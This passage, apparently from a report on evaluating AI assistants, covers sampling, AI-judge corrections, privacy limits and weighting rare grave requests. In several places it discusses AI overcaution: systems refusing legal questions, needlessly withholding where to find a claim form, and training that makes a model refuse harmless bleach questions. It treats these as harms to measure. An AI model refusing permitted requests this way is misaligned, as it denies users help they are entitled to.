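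The justices would learn slowly from the lottery. With 30 random appeals a year, a problem that arises in 1 percent of appeals has a 26 percent chance of appearing in any one year and a 95 percent chance within ten. Epps and Ortman also worry that the justices might approve the lower courts' decisions without much thought so they can get back to the cases they care about. People who rule on plain AI requests may become careless in the same way, especially if they know which requests are plain. Mixing plain requests with the others, without labels, would help.

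Human rulings on plain requests are also expensive for what each one reveals, but AI judges can reduce the number needed. Suppose an AI judge approves a direct answer for 95 percent of all logged requests, and on a random sample people approve direct answers 3 percentage points more often than the judge does. Adding that difference gives an estimated human approval rate of 98 percent for all the requests. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's average error provided the sample is random or the developer corrects for known differences in the chance of selection. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a judge can reduce the number of human reviews needed even if it agrees with people only moderately. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the judge's scores, and adding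 further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify the cost.

A random sample is thin in any single subject. Of 500 requests, perhaps five concern eviction. Kawano and colleagues deal with this by moving each subject's estimate towards the pattern in the other subjects. The subject's own estimate gets the weight

γ = σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

where σ² measures how much subjects really differ from that pattern and d is the variance of the estimate. If subjects typically differ by 4 points and the eviction estimate has a typical error of 8, γ is 0.2, and the other 0.8 goes to the general pattern. This improved accuracy in both of the datasets they studied. But if eviction is the one subject that needs different treatment, the method will make it look more normal than it is.

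### Keeping rulings within their scope

A correct ruling may still affect requests that the people who made it never considered. They can reduce this risk by writing down its intended scope. For example, they could state that a ruling about the shopper's $800 offer covers decisions about settling while an injury is still healing, but not deadlines, claim forms or the meaning of words in the offer. Writing this takes time, and a narrow scope leaves more requests without any ruling. A model may also misread the note's general wording, so the developer still has to check how the model applies it.

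The developer can check a ruling by running the system on random ordinary requests before and after adding it. If the ruling makes one answer in 200 worse, a test on 200 requests has a 37 percent chance of missing the problem, while a test on 600 has a 5 percent chance. People don't have to read all 1,200 answers from the larger test, because an AI judge can pick out the pairs whose substance has changed, and people can then decide which answer in each pair is better. But the judge may overlook a change, and the comparison can't reveal mistakes that were already there. The developer also has to keep the test requests out of training and replace them from time to time, or the system will gradually become good at those particular requests.

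Both the weights and the tests go out of date when usage changes. If a new group of users doubles the share of contested requests from 2 to 4 percent, the share that should get a direct answer falls only from 98 to 97 percent, but the number of contested requests doubles. Regular sampling would reveal this. Kawano and colleagues mention a method, used by Pinterest, that estimates how much content breaks platform rules from a daily random sample. But even a fresh random sample reflects the system's effect on its users. If people learn that the system refuses legal questions, they will stop asking them, and the refusals will seem to affect fewer people than they do.

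### Private conversations

These checks need real requests, which often contain private information. The shopper's question might include her name, her employer and her medical history. A developer can limit human review to users who have agreed to it, but those users may ask different things from users who haven't. Suppose 20 percent of requests come from users who haven't agreed, and a direct answer is right for 98 percent of the requests reviewers can see and 93 percent of the rest. The figure for all requests is then 97 percent, but reviewers will estimate about 98 percent even if they check every request they can see.

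A developer can set group weights without anyone reading the conversations, because the weights require only the share of each kind of request, which an automatic classifier can count inside the company's systems. People could then rule on similar requests from users who have given permission. If the rules also forbid automatic processing, the developer has to guess how the hidden requests differ from the visible ones and can't use the visible ones to check that guess.

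Removing personal details protects users but can remove facts that decide the case. The deadline for the shopper's claim depends on where she fell, and whether she should accept $800 depends on her injury. If a language model replaces those details with invented ones, reviewers can rule on a complete story, but the case is then partly generated and has the biases of the model that rewrote it.

### Rare but grave requests

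A set of cases that matched ordinary use exactly would contain almost no emergencies. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from a parent whose child has just swallowed a poison. A random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 10 percent chance of including such a request, and weighting by frequency would give any ruling on it almost no influence. Yet a bad answer to that parent could lead to the child's death, whereas needlessly refusing to say where to find a claim form would waste a few minutes.

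To take account of this, a developer can add up expected harm instead of counting errors:

expected harm = Σ fᵢ eᵢ gᵢ

where f is how often a kind of request occurs, e is how often the system gets it wrong, and g is how grave a mistake would be. Suppose a mistake about poison is 100,000 times as grave as one about a plain request. A million requests include about 980,000 plain ones and ten about poison. At equal error rates, those ten account for slightly more expected harm than all the plain requests together.

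Farquhar and colleagues prove that the ideal chance of picking a case is proportional to the loss it causes. If the loss reflects how serious a case is, a developer should pick serious cases far more often than they occur, then give them less weight to correct for this when measuring total harm. The developer has to estimate the losses because they aren't known in advance.

The numbers for gravity are value judgments, and people could easily disagree about them by a factor of ten. Adding up harm also allows enough saved minutes to outweigh a death, which many people would reject. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate limit for grave requests, such as an error rate below 1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets that limit, the developer needs about 300 test cases without an error. If one request in 100,000 is grave, finding that many would take about 30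 million real conversations, so generated cases are hard to avoid here.

Training on hundreds of poison cases could make a model refuse harmless questions about bleach or tablets, so the case set needs some of those harmless questions too. The test on ordinary requests can show whether there are enough.
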